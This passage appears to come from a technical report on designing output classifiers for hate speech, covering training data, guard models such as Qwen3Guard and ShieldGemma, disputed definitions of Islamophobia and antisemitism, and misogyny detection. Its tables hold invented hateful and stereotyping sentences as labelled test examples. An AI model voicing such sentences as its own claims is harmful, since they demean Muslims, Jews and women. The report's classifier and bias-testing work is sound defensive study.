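OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that applies a written policy. A reasoning model seems the better choice while a rule is new or examples are scarce, and a trained classifier is probably better for a settled rule that applies to millions of answers a day.

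OpenAI combines the two for some kinds of content. Small, fast classifiers select the texts that might be relevant, and a reasoning model reviews only those. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computation. The drawback is that texts the classifiers miss never reach the reasoning model. If the classifiers catch 95% of violating texts and the reasoning model recognises 90% of those, together they catch about 86%.

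### Where training examples come from

A classifier needs many examples of abuse, but abuse is rare in ordinary use. In random samples of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the texts were hateful and 0.55% were harassment. At that rate, annotators who label 2,000 texts will find about three hateful ones.

The researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large batch of traffic, and annotators received some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This raised the share of hateful texts to 3.09% and the share of harassment to 6.41%. However, hateful texts that the classifier confidently scores low, such as polite stereotypes, can reach annotators only through the random part of the sample.

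Before they had enough labelled traffic, the researchers relied on public datasets and examples written by GPT-3. They later compared training sets by testing classifiers on OpenAI's traffic, using a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds:

| Training data | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.55 | 0.33 |
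| The same, plus 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic | 0.84 | 0.45 |

The labelled traffic had an advantage because it resembled the test data, which is a good reason for a company to label answers from its own chatbot, even if it starts with public data. Synthetic examples helped only when the researchers curated them. Adding a large amount of generated text, labelled by what the prompt had asked for, made the classifier worse.

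The labels also need checking. Markov and colleagues periodically split their training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They audited a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, annotators relabelled every text where the two differed.

Abusive answers are especially hard to collect because most chatbots are trained not to produce them. Qwen Team therefore generated unsafe answers with base models, which have not yet had that training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, which reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. This is an inexpensive way to label part of a training set of 1.19 million examples, but related models may make the same mistakes, which voting won't correct.

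### Matched pairs

Classifiers often learn shortcuts. An early version of OpenAI's model gave the words "black women" a high score for hate. Markov and colleagues also found that 17 of the 21 training examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, so the phrase alone predicted the label well. Even the "#" symbol raised the score, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

A matched pair is two examples that differ only in the feature that should decide the label. OpenAI's researchers filled templates such as "[subject] is narrow-minded" with either a real group or an object such as "black blanket". The classifier had to learn that neither a group's name nor a negative adjective alone makes a text hateful. These were the curated examples that raised the hate score in the table from 0.42 to 0.55, and they reduced the bias but did not remove it.

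The choice of pair determines which shortcut the classifier loses. Qwen Team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which teaches a model to ignore "make" but leaves "bomb" as strong a clue as before. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a more demanding method: each harmful example has a harmless partner with the same topic and similar vocabulary, but a different intent. Across seven test sets, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. HaloGuard screens only requests, but the same method could produce pairs for an output classifier, such as these invented ones:

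| Feature that changes | Violates the rule | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| What the text criticises | "Catholics are narrow-minded." | "The Catholic school's budget plan is narrow-minded." |
| Whether the text endorses the claim | "Muslims are dishonest." | "It is a lie that Muslims are dishonest." |
| What the text states about the group | "All immigrants are vermin." | "All immigrants must register by June." |

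### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Most guard models sort texts into safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial," for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or on a company's policy. A developer can run it in strict mode, which treats these texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe.

Qwen Team did not have enough disputed examples from annotators, so it used models to find texts for the "controversial" label. It split the training data into two parts. On each part it trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, then used both to label the other part. Texts on which the two models disagreed were labelled "controversial". The report contradicts itself about which model was stricter. It calls the model trained with extra safe examples "strict", but its preliminary experiment found that extra safe examples make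 a model more permissive.

The two modes performed very differently on requests. On the Aegis test set, which has a strict policy, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive test set from 2022, it had 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. On English answers, which matter more for an output classifier, the modes were within two points on six of seven test sets. The report's average scores use whichever mode did better on each test set, so they are somewhat higher than a company can expect, because it has to pick a mode before it knows which one suits its users.

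The label is useful for finding texts to review, but it doesn't replace a record of annotators' votes. If neither model flags a politely worded stereotype, its label will be "safe", even if annotators would have split three to two.

### Whether written definitions change decisions

Written policies are appealing because a developer can fix a mistake by explaining the rule better. Chance and Chang tested this on a difficult case, reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts, 100 each for an anti-Black, a homophobic and a misogynistic slur. They compared the decisions of four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation model) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) with the majority view of annotators from the relevant community.

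Agreement was poor across all the posts, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been correct that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model had higher accuracy, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request, but the comparison is a little unfair because its designers built it for chatbot conversations and the posts were not requests.

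The definitions described reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or group identity, and derogatory use as an expression of a low opinion. The models' explanations mentioned features of the post, such as emoji, hashtags and colloquial language, when the prompt had no definitions, but repeated the prompt's wording when it did, whichever label the model assigned. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the prompt with definitions, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the anti-Black slur was derogatory.

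The definitions had a smaller and less reliable effect on decisions. When they changed a label, the new label was usually right for Gemma 2 but usually wrong for Llama 3 and WildChat.

ShieldGemma seemed to improve most. After its policy was changed to say that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average violation score fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the anti-Black slur, the falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Much of the improvement came from flagging less of everything, which raised F1 because most of the posts were reclaimed uses. A developer who looked only at F1 would have thought that the model was applying the exception. The developer can test this by checking whether scores also fall for texts that the exception does not cover.

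The audit tested only one set of definitions and did not include a model trained to reason through a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. It also analysed written explanations from OpenAI's moderation model, which normally returns only scores, without explaining clearly how it obtained them. The ShieldGemma result doesn't depend on those explanations and is the most useful one for developers who plan to add exceptions to a policy.

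### How far systems disagree

Two classifiers can give very different scores to the same hateful sentence. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and added one of about 55 hostile phrases, such as "are ruining our country". Most also ended with a call to action, which ranged from protest to extermination. Because every group appeared with the same phrases, the researchers could compare scores across groups as well as across systems.

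The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for the moderation service of Mistral, a French AI company. For sentences about Christians, Perspective averaged 0.59, OpenAI's moderation service 0.81 and Mistral's 0.97. For "woke people", OpenAI's average was 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. The systems agreed most closely on some of the most severe slurs. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

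The researchers also generated positive sentences, which show more clearly what each system responds to. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. When positive sentences contained slurs for Black people, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them from 0.86 to nearly 1, and OpenAI's service scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude's scores apparently reflected the hatefulness of the slur itself, while OpenAI's depended more on the praise around it.

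These gaps exaggerate the disagreement about hate speech, because the seven scores measure different things. The study used Perspective's toxicity score, which also covers rudeness. The general-purpose models rated each sentence from 1 to 10 without a definition of hate speech, because the researchers wanted to see how each model would apply the term. The test also counted hostile statements about racists and Nazis as hateful, though many policies would allow them. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as hate speech rather than what a sentence means. The systems date from 2024, and newer versions may behave differently.

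A company cannot replace one classifier with another and keep its old threshold. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flagged a sentence for hate at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. If a sentence scored 0.5 on both, OpenAI's service would flag it and Mistral's would not.

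## Recognising hatred of Muslims and other religious groups

Most rules on religious hatred protect believers but allow criticism of their beliefs and institutions. "Islam's inheritance rules are unfair to daughters" criticises a doctrine, while "Muslims don't love their daughters" attacks people. Similarly, a chatbot should be able to explain how Catholic bishops covered up child abuse, but it shouldn't call Catholics child abusers.

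Some sentences fall between criticism of a religion and hatred of its followers. "Islam is a violent religion" mentions no people, but anyone who believes it will probably trust Muslims less. Much of the argument over how to define Islamophobia is about sentences like this one, and there is a similar problem in defining antisemitism, with sentences about Israel. A classifier that follows one definition will therefore get some sentences wrong when judged by another.

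### The dispute over Islamophobia

A widely cited definition by the political scientist Erik Bleich describes Islamophobia as "indiscriminate negative attitudes or emotions directed at Islam or Muslims". It treats hostility to the religion and hostility to its followers alike, so it excludes criticism only through the word "indiscriminate". Under this definition, a complaint about inheritance rules does not count as Islamophobia, but a condemnation of Islam as a whole does.

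Other definitions treat Islamophobia as a form of racism. In 2018 the All-Party Parliamentary Group on British Muslims, a group of MPs and peers, defined it as a type of racism that targets Muslimness or perceived Muslimness. This definition fits cases where people identify Muslims by name, dress or skin colour, as they often do, and sometimes mistake Sikhs for Muslims. Free-speech critics reply that Islam is a set of beliefs open to people of any race, and that "Muslimness" is vague enough to include practices such as veiling, which people should be free to criticise.

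The Runnymede Trust, a British think tank on racial equality, helped to popularise the word "Islamophobia" in the 1990s. Its *Systemic and silent* (2026) describes Islamophobia as built into the systems that shape people's lives, and uses data on education, employment and housing to examine its effects. That may be a good way to study disadvantage, but it doesn't identify anything a classifier could detect in a single text.

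The British government chose a narrower term, "anti-Muslim hostility", after a backlash from right-wing organisations, as Jeraj reports in *No anti-Muslim hostility tsar six months after government pledge* (2026). *A Definition of Anti-Muslim Hostility*, which the government published in March 2026, covers crimes against people because they are Muslim or seem to be, and unlawful discrimination meant to disadvantage Muslims. It also covers stereotyping Muslims as a group with fixed negative characteristics, but only "with the intention of encouraging hatred against them". The accompanying text protects criticism, ridicule and insults aimed at Islam. The definition applies to England and has no legal force.

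The government's definition of anti-Muslim hostility has critics on both sides. Evangelical Times' *Government publishes controversial ‘Islamophobia’ definition, to the dismay of free speech supporters* (2026) reports fears that it will hinder criticism of Islamic beliefs. The text explicitly protects such criticism, so the more plausible worry is that cautious institutions will apply the definition too broadly. Some Muslim organisations think it covers too little. Javed's *‘Anti-Muslim hostility’ definition falls short, say senior Muslim figures* (2026) reports that the Islamophobia Response Unit will not adopt it because it focuses on intent and hostility instead of racism. The sociologist Nasar Meer takes a middle position in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2026).

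The dispute was still open in late 2026. In September, Jeraj found that only one of the ten local councils with the highest proportion of Muslim residents had adopted the government's definition, while two used other definitions. The government had also not yet appointed an adviser to oversee the use of its definition. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised in October to appoint one, according to *UK leader Burnham promises to fight anti-Muslim hatred after 'decade of division'* (Shehadi, 2026). In November, Zeteo's *Hate In the UK* (2026) criticised the government for still refusing to accept the parliamentary group's definition.

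A company should not copy the government's wording into a classifier's policy, because the classifier can't detect intentions and it is doubtful whether a chatbot has any. Read literally, the intent test could exempt every stereotype the chatbot writes. Under a more workable rule, the classifier would flag text that presents Muslims as a group with fixed negative traits and endorses that view.

### The dispute over antisemitism

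The best-known definition of antisemitism comes from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. It describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". This wording is too vague to use on its own, so its examples matter more. One example is denying Jews the right to self-determination, for instance by claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. IHRA also states that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic. The British government adopted the definition in 2016.

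Critics argue that the examples about Israel blur the line between hostility to Jews and criticism of a state. Some of these critics prefer the Jerusalem Declaration, which defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and separately describes critical statements about Israel that are not antisemitic in themselves. The declaration protects more political speech, but Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, consider it difficult to automate because many of its distinctions depend on context and the speaker's intent. They based their study on IHRA's definition instead.

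Developers who choose the IHRA definition of antisemitism still have a lot to decide about how to apply it. Wiedemann and Wehrend turned the definition into 26 categories, one of which covers accusations that Israel is committing genocide against Palestinians. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) also used the definition in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, but they explain that a tweet saying weapons made in Israel "are used for genocide" is not antisemitic because it contains no antisemitic trope. A developer who combined the two datasets would train a classifier on contradictory labels.

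The choice also affects research findings. Wiedemann and Wehrend report a surge of antisemitism on German Facebook after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Accusations of genocide were the largest category. They acknowledge that more and more observers now consider the accusation correct, but argue that it was probably not yet true during the period they studied, which ended in January 2024. A reader who disagrees would not count those accusations as antisemitic, and so would find a smaller surge.

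Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, avoided much of this problem by keeping only types of incident that count as antisemitic under both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration. They dropped reports whose only labels concerned hostility to Israel. A company could similarly automatically block content that both definitions cover and score contested statements about Israel as a separate attribute.

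### Four pairs of sentences

Each pair of invented sentences below has a milder sentence followed by a more hostile one on the same subject. The labels are interpretations, and supporters of each definition might dispute some of them.

| Sentence | Bleich | Parliamentary group, 2018 | UK government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Islam is a backward religion." | Islamophobic | Disputed | Protected |
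| "Muslims are a backward people." | Islamophobic | Islamophobic | Hostility, if meant to encourage hatred |
| "The new mosque will make parking worse." | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "One more mosque and this street won't be English any more." | Probably Islamophobic | Probably Islamophobic | Unclear |

| Sentence | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration | Wiedemann and Wehrend's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
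| "Israel runs an apartheid system in the West Bank." | Depends on context | Not antisemitic in itself | Probably acceptable |
| "Israel has been a racist project since 1948." | Probably antisemitic | Not antisemitic in itself | Antisemitic |
| "A pro-Israel lobby group spent millions on the election." | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "Jews decided the election." | Antisemitic | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |

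The definitions give the same result for the statements about parking and about who decided the election. They differ most on "Islam is a backward religion" and "Israel has been a racist project since 1948", which condemn a religion and a state without mentioning the people who belong to them.

A company may restrict the opinions its chatbot expresses more than a government may restrict a citizen's speech. It could reasonably stop the chatbot from calling Islam backward in its own voice, but still let it help a student write an essay defending that view. To tell the two apart, the classifier would need to see the student's request.

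### Weak and strong Islamophobia

An early classifier for this attribute shows how hard the milder cases are. *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media* (Vidgen and Yasseri, 2018) uses Bleich's definition and divides tweets into three classes. Strong Islamophobia is explicit negativity about all Muslims, such as calling them barbarians or demanding a ban on them. Weak Islamophobia is either a milder negative remark about all Muslims, such as a comment on how "different" they are, or explicit negativity about some of them. All other tweets are classed as "none".

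Three experts in British politics and prejudice labelled 4,000 tweets, a quarter of them found by searching for "Muslims" and "Islam". By majority vote, 3,106 tweets were not Islamophobic, 484 were weakly Islamophobic and 410 strongly so. The experts agreed well on strong Islamophobia (kappa 0.91) and less well on weak Islamophobia (0.74). The researchers then discarded most of the non-Islamophobic tweets to make the three classes about the same size, which left 1,341 tweets for training.

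The classifier represented words as lists of numbers learned from 140 million tweets. To test it, the researchers drew 100 new tweets from each class that it had predicted, and the same experts labelled them without seeing the predictions:

| Classifier's label | Experts: none | Experts: weak | Experts: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| Weak | 22 | 68 | 10 |
| Strong | 4 | 23 | 73 |

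The overall accuracy was 77%. The classifier rarely confused "none" with "strong", so most of its errors involved the weak class. When it processed 109,488 tweets from far-right accounts, it labelled 51,858 of them weakly or strongly Islamophobic. At the error rates in the table, about 8,700 of those, or one in six, would not have been Islamophobic at all, though some would have attacked immigrants or other groups. In ordinary chatbot answers, where hatred is much rarer, a much larger share of the flags would be wrong.

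The weak class is too broad for automatic blocking. Vidgen and Yasseri's examples of it include sharing a news story about a terrorist attack and emphasising that the attacker was a Muslim. A chatbot that summarises the same story might have to mention the attacker's religion to explain the motive. Scoring the weak and strong classes separately is still useful, because a company could then block strong cases and send weak ones for review.

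### Ethnicity, codes and polite arguments

Religious hatred often overlaps with hostility based on race or nationality. The UK government points out that hostility to Muslims also affects Sikhs, Hindus and people who have left Islam, because attackers judge by appearance. A slur that mocks head coverings can therefore be racist, anti-Muslim or both, and the text may not show which. Words for nationalities can also be ambiguous. "Israelis" can mean the citizens of Israel or serve as a substitute for "Jews", and a complaint about "Pakistanis" may be about their religion. A single hate score is enough if a company only needs to block the text, but the company needs separate scores if it wants to know which groups its chatbot insults.

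Coded terms are another difficulty. Ul Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse*, collected posts from extremist platforms, mostly 4chan, where users distort the word "Muslim" by adding "slime" or "rat". GPT-4 handled these slurs well. When the researchers asked it to score posts containing coded terms from 0 to 1 for hatred of Muslims, the average was 0.88. Ordinary words used as insults were harder to detect. GPT-4 seemed to treat a sarcastic "Abdul" aimed at a stranger as just a name, and it gave a post about someone's "Mohammedan friends" a score of 0.1.

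The test doesn't show how often GPT-4 would flag acceptable text, because it compared the average score with a fixed value of 0.5 instead of the scores of harmless posts. A history book may use "Mohammedan" because its sources do, and Abdul is a common name. A list of banned words would work for the invented slurs, but including the names would flag a lot of harmless text.

Ul Mustafa and colleagues also compared Perspective's toxicity scores for 350 Islamophobic and 350 antisemitic posts. The Islamophobic posts averaged 0.67 and the antisemitic ones 0.40, and they concluded that hatred of Muslims is more toxic. The gap more likely arose because they found many of the Islamophobic posts by searching for slurs, but collected the antisemitic ones with coded terms such as "control". The scores still show that Perspective can miss antisemitism. A post asking why "our zionist occupied government"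 would arrest one of its own scored only 0.30, so a screen that blocked text at 0.5 would have let this conspiracy theory through.

Some hateful texts contain no slurs or coded terms. "I have nothing against Muslims, but a country can absorb only so many before it stops being safe" is polite and phrased as an argument, but it treats every Muslim as a danger. GPT-4 classified this kind of content poorly even when Ul Mustafa and colleagues told it that all the posts were Islamophobic and asked only for the theme. Its F1 score was 0.53 for hostility to Muslim immigrants, compared with 0.88 for attacks on the Prophet Muhammad, which often repeated the same few insults.

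This dataset also labels disrespect towards the Prophet as Islamophobia. The UK government's definition protects ridicule of a religion, so a company that follows that definition would have to relabel many of these posts before using them for training.

AI-generated hatred can also be subtle. CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, examined 307 AI-generated posts that it had confirmed to be antisemitic (*AI-Generated Antisemitism*, 2026). About four-fifths came from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, so the findings may not apply to text. Platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts. Those that stayed online were typically implicit, using jokes, stereotypes or disclaimers such as "#satire" to obscure their intent. Any exemption for fiction or satire should therefore depend on what the text does rather than how its author labels it.

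### Detecting antisemitism from a written definition

Recent work more often gives a general-purpose language model a definition instead of training a special classifier. Patel and colleagues tested eight freely downloadable models on 11,315 English tweets about Jews and Israel, 17% of which annotators using the IHRA definition had labelled antisemitic. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 of 0.66, when the prompt told it to look for sarcasm, quotations and news reporting and to determine whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. The researchers ran each tweet 30 times and took the majority answer.

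The definition seems to have helped less than these questions. Two of the models got worse when the researchers added IHRA's examples to its short definition. Most of the models may have done better without the step that told them to compare the tweet with the definition. This fits what Chance and Chang found with definitions of reclaimed slurs.

Patel and colleagues also studied 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. A quarter were quotations or news reports, and these made up most of the antisemitic tweets that the models missed. The models also wrongly flagged a tweet whose author had typed a slur instead of "likes" by mistake, and one about the baseball player Kiké Hernández.

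Newer models have scored higher. Wiedemann and Wehrend gave 15 models a detailed codebook, with examples of what does and does not count as antisemitism, and tested them on 803 German posts from Facebook and Telegram. Google's Gemma 4 31b had the highest F1, 0.83. This is not directly comparable with 0.66, because the German test was probably easier. About 36% of its posts were antisemitic, judging by the published precision, recall and accuracy, and precision tends to rise when such posts are common. The expert whose labels served as the correct answers agreed with a second person on only about 86% of posts, so a higher score might partly reflect how closely a model matches that expert's labelling habits.

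Many older models classified posts more accurately when they could see who had written them. Someone who knows that a report comes from the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a Jewish weekly, is unlikely to mistake it for antisemitism. Names helped the latest Gemma and Qwen models little or not at all, apparently because these models could already recognise reporting and criticism from the text. This is encouraging for screening chatbot answers, which come without an author's name.

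The results for individual categories are less encouraging. These are F1 scores for gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose OpenAI model that Wiedemann and Wehrend chose for the full dataset because it was fast:

| Category | F1 |
|---|---|
| Calls to boycott Israel | 0.81 |
| Comparisons of Israel with apartheid | 0.75 |
| Jewish power and conspiracies | 0.74 |
| Accusations of genocide | 0.72 |
| Jews or Israelis as liars | 0.38 |
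| Jews or Israelis as evil | 0.37 |
| Jews or Israelis as immoral | 0.37 |

The model recognised conspiracy theories well, but most of its other high scores were for political claims with distinctive words, and people disagree about whether those claims are antisemitic. It was much worse at recognising old stereotypes about character, which would count as antisemitic under both definitions when they target Jews. Some categories had fewer than 20 examples, so the exact scores are unreliable. Still, a company that looked only at the overall F1 could end up with a screen that catches political arguments but misses the stereotypes.

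Written definitions can help with some of those stereotypes. Halevy and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model to classify reports of antisemitic incidents. Definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as classic antisemitic tropes, while labelled examples helped more with actions, such as assaults. The researchers also show a report of an antisemitic incident to which Perspective gave low scores. This was a failure for their purpose of finding incidents, but it would be correct for an output classifier, because an accurate report of an attack on a synagogue is acceptable text.

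### Hindus, Christians and other groups

Developers have fewer specialised tools for other religions. *HP-BERT* (2025) describes a classifier for anti-Hindu posts about Covid-19, trained on tweets that its developers collected using keywords such as "temple". In one tweet, the writer repeats a complaint that India needs "world-class hospitals, not temples" and answers that temples were building Covid hospitals. The complaint is about public spending, but it may also be hostile to Hindus, depending on who makes it and why. A classifier trained on tweets collected with a few keywords during one period of Indian politics may not work well on a chatbot's answer about caste or yoga.

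For Christians, Sikhs and Buddhists, a company will probably have to rely on a general hate classifier. The company should test it on each group separately, because scores for the same hostile phrases can vary with the group named, as they did in Fasching and Lelkes's study. It can start with a few hundred sentences that differ only in the group they name, then add criticism of each religion's doctrines to check that the classifier does not flag it as hate. This criticism has to be written separately for each religion, because a sentence about Christian bishops makes no sense if "Christian" is changed to "Sikh".

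### What the models write

Abid and colleagues reported in 2021 that GPT-3 produced violent continuations of text about Muslims. That model only completed sentences, but companies now use models to reason and make decisions. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested six leading models on 1,200 prompts that reflect these uses. Associations between Muslims and violence were 12 to 34% stronger when models reasoned step by step than when they completed a text directly. The associations rose by 18 to 27% when the models had retrieved news about recent conflicts. These increases are relative, so a 33% increase could be a change from 3% to 4%.

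In the same study, models also made simulated decisions about loans, job applicants, refugee claims and content moderation. The decisions showed a gap of 9 to 22 percentage points between Muslim and non-Muslim cases with identical evidence. An output classifier would not catch this bias, because a sentence like "Application declined" is not hateful and the bias shows up only when someone compares many decisions.

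Tests of antisemitism usually check whether a chatbot recognises and rejects it. The ADL (Anti-Defamation League), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, used people and AI models to evaluate more than 25,000 chats with six models. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did best. The ADL's index covers bias against Zionists and Zionism as well as Jews, so someone who prefers the Jerusalem Declaration's definition of antisemitism might rank the models differently.

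For a second ADL test, in March 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, ten times each in English and in Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that every model identified and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. For example, when asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran was "Jewlike", Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope in English but mostly discussed geopolitical strategy in Persian. When asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok firmly rejected the idea in English, but one of its Persian answers said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

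The scoring was qualitative. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English, GPT-4.1 summarised them to suggest themes, and the researchers then read all the answers. A native speaker checked a sample of 20. Machine translation might have made some of the Persian sound vaguer than it was, and the report doesn't give error rates for each model. It also gives a total of 800 answers, although the method it describes would produce only 640. The quoted examples are clear enough to show that a gap exists, but they don't establish its size.

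ADL suggests two reasons for the gap. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common insult, so it often appears in training data without comment, and far less text in Persian than in English explains why such language is antisemitic. A guard model trained on similar data could have the same weakness. Good results in English may not carry over to Persian, so a company that serves Persian speakers needs Persian test examples from people who know the language. Even an accurate classifier would not fix every poor answer in ADL's test, because some, such as an evasive reply about geopolitics, aren't hate speech.

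Overt antisemitism from a major chatbot is unusual enough to make the news, as Grok's posts did in July 2025, but text that looks harmless can still contain stereotypes. Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead had ChatGPT list 126 typically Jewish names and 126 non-Jewish ones and write a short biography for each. They removed the names and all references to religion, then asked a different AI model to rate the characters' personalities. It rated the characters who had originally had Jewish names as more competent, privileged and dominant, but less warm and likeable.

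The study used older models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and asking for "typically Jewish" names may itself have encouraged stereotypes. But the result shows that even a better classifier would miss this kind of stereotype if it screened each text separately. A biography of a brilliant, rather cold lawyer called Ethan Katz breaks no reasonable rule, so a screen should pass it. To find the stereotype, a company would have to generate hundreds of biographies and compare the averages for different groups.

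## Recognising misogyny

None of the published schemes compared earlier has a misogyny attribute. A company that wants to catch hostility to women has to look for it within broader categories such as hate and harassment, or train a classifier for it.

Researchers usually define misogyny as hatred of women and use "sexism" more broadly. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, define sexist content as any abuse aimed at women because of their gender, including subtle prejudice that expresses no hatred. They note that other researchers use "misogyny" for nearly the same range of content. Because usage varies, a developer needs to read a dataset's guideline, not just its name, to know what it covers.

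### Hostility, stereotypes, sexual harassment and threats

Suppose an office chatbot helps someone write about Priya, who runs a sales team. These invented sentences could all count as sexist, but a company might treat them differently:

- Hostility to women: "Women like Priya ruin every team they run."
- Sexist stereotyping: "As a woman, Priya will be better at keeping the peace than at closing deals."
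- Sexual harassment: "Wear the red dress again, Priya, and I'll sign whatever you like."
- Threat: "Someone should follow Priya home and teach her a lesson."

A company might want a person to look at the threat immediately, while the stereotype may only need rewriting. A toxicity score can't support that decision because it measures rudeness. It would probably be high for both the hostile sentence and the threat, with nothing to distinguish them. It would probably be low for the other two, which contain no rude words.

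The same comment can get very different scores for toxicity and sexism. When Kirk and colleagues were collecting comments from two websites, they took 1,000 from each site for which Perspective's toxicity score and a sexism classifier's score differed by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these gaps were presumably the sexism classifier's mistakes, but a company that screened only for toxicity would still miss a lot of polite sexism.

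An insult to a woman is not necessarily misogynistic. *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) found 64 personal attacks on women in its Reddit data and classed half of them as misogynistic. Calling a female politician an idiot who has no clue is abuse, but the insult doesn't depend on her being a woman. A general harassment rule covers both kinds of attack, so the distinction matters mainly to a company that allows ordinary insults or wants to know how often its chatbot demeans women.

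Separating stereotypes from hostility is harder, partly because there are fewer examples. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) contains 867 comments, with 377 labelled "misogyny" and only 44 labelled "gender stereotyping". A GPT model's labels closely matched the final ones, even when it had to distinguish stereotyping from misogyny. But language models had generated annotations for the dataset, so this is weaker evidence than a match with independent human labels would be.

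### Where the services would put a misogynistic answer

The table applies three written schemes to the sentences about Priya and to two more. As before, the entries are readings of the definitions.

| Text | OpenAI | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women like Priya ruin every team they run." | Hate, harassment | Hate, harassment | Hate |
| "As a woman, Priya will be better at keeping the peace than at closing deals." | Unclear | Probably hate | Probably hate |
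| "Wear the red dress again, Priya, and I'll sign whatever you like." | Harassment, possibly sexual | Probably harassment | Unclear |
| "Someone should follow Priya home and teach her a lesson." | Threatening harassment | Harassment | Violent or non-violent crimes |
| "If Priya went to his hotel room, she knew what to expect." | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly sex-related crimes |
| "Women have nothing left to complain about at work." | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable |

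Llama Guard has no general harassment category, so the remark about the red dress violates its rules only if an annotator decides that it endorses sexual harassment. As Chance and Chang note, WildGuard classifies a text as harmful or harmless without giving the category of harm, so a developer cannot use it to count misogynistic answers. Detecting sexualised images of women requires a separate image classifier.

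The sentences about the hotel room and about complaints at work are the most likely to fit none of the categories. The first blames a woman for what a man did to her, the second denies that discrimination exists, and neither insults anyone directly. Kirk and colleagues count both as sexist, under "prejudiced discussion". A company should be cautious about blocking the denials automatically, because a chatbot must be able to discuss how much of a pay gap comes from discrimination. Victim-blaming is easier to prohibit, and a developer whose guard model reads a written policy could add a sentence about it to that policy.

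General hate classifiers may also miss misogyny because of how the training data was labelled. Guest and colleagues cite an earlier study in which crowdsourced annotators tended to label sexist posts as merely offensive, but racist and homophobic posts as hate speech. A classifier trained on labels like these would learn to give sexism a lower hate score than racism or homophobia.

### Two labelled collections

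Much of the early work used a set of about 17,000 tweets, a fifth of them labelled sexist. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single person wrote 70% of the sexist tweets, so a classifier could do well on the dataset by learning that person's style.

Guest and colleagues collected whole conversations from Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums. They chose 34 forums that were misogynistic or discussed related subjects, and added 71 at random. Two or three of the six trained annotators read each comment in the context of its conversation, and the annotators discussed disagreements in weekly meetings until they reached a consensus. They produced 6,567 labels, 699 of them for misogyny.

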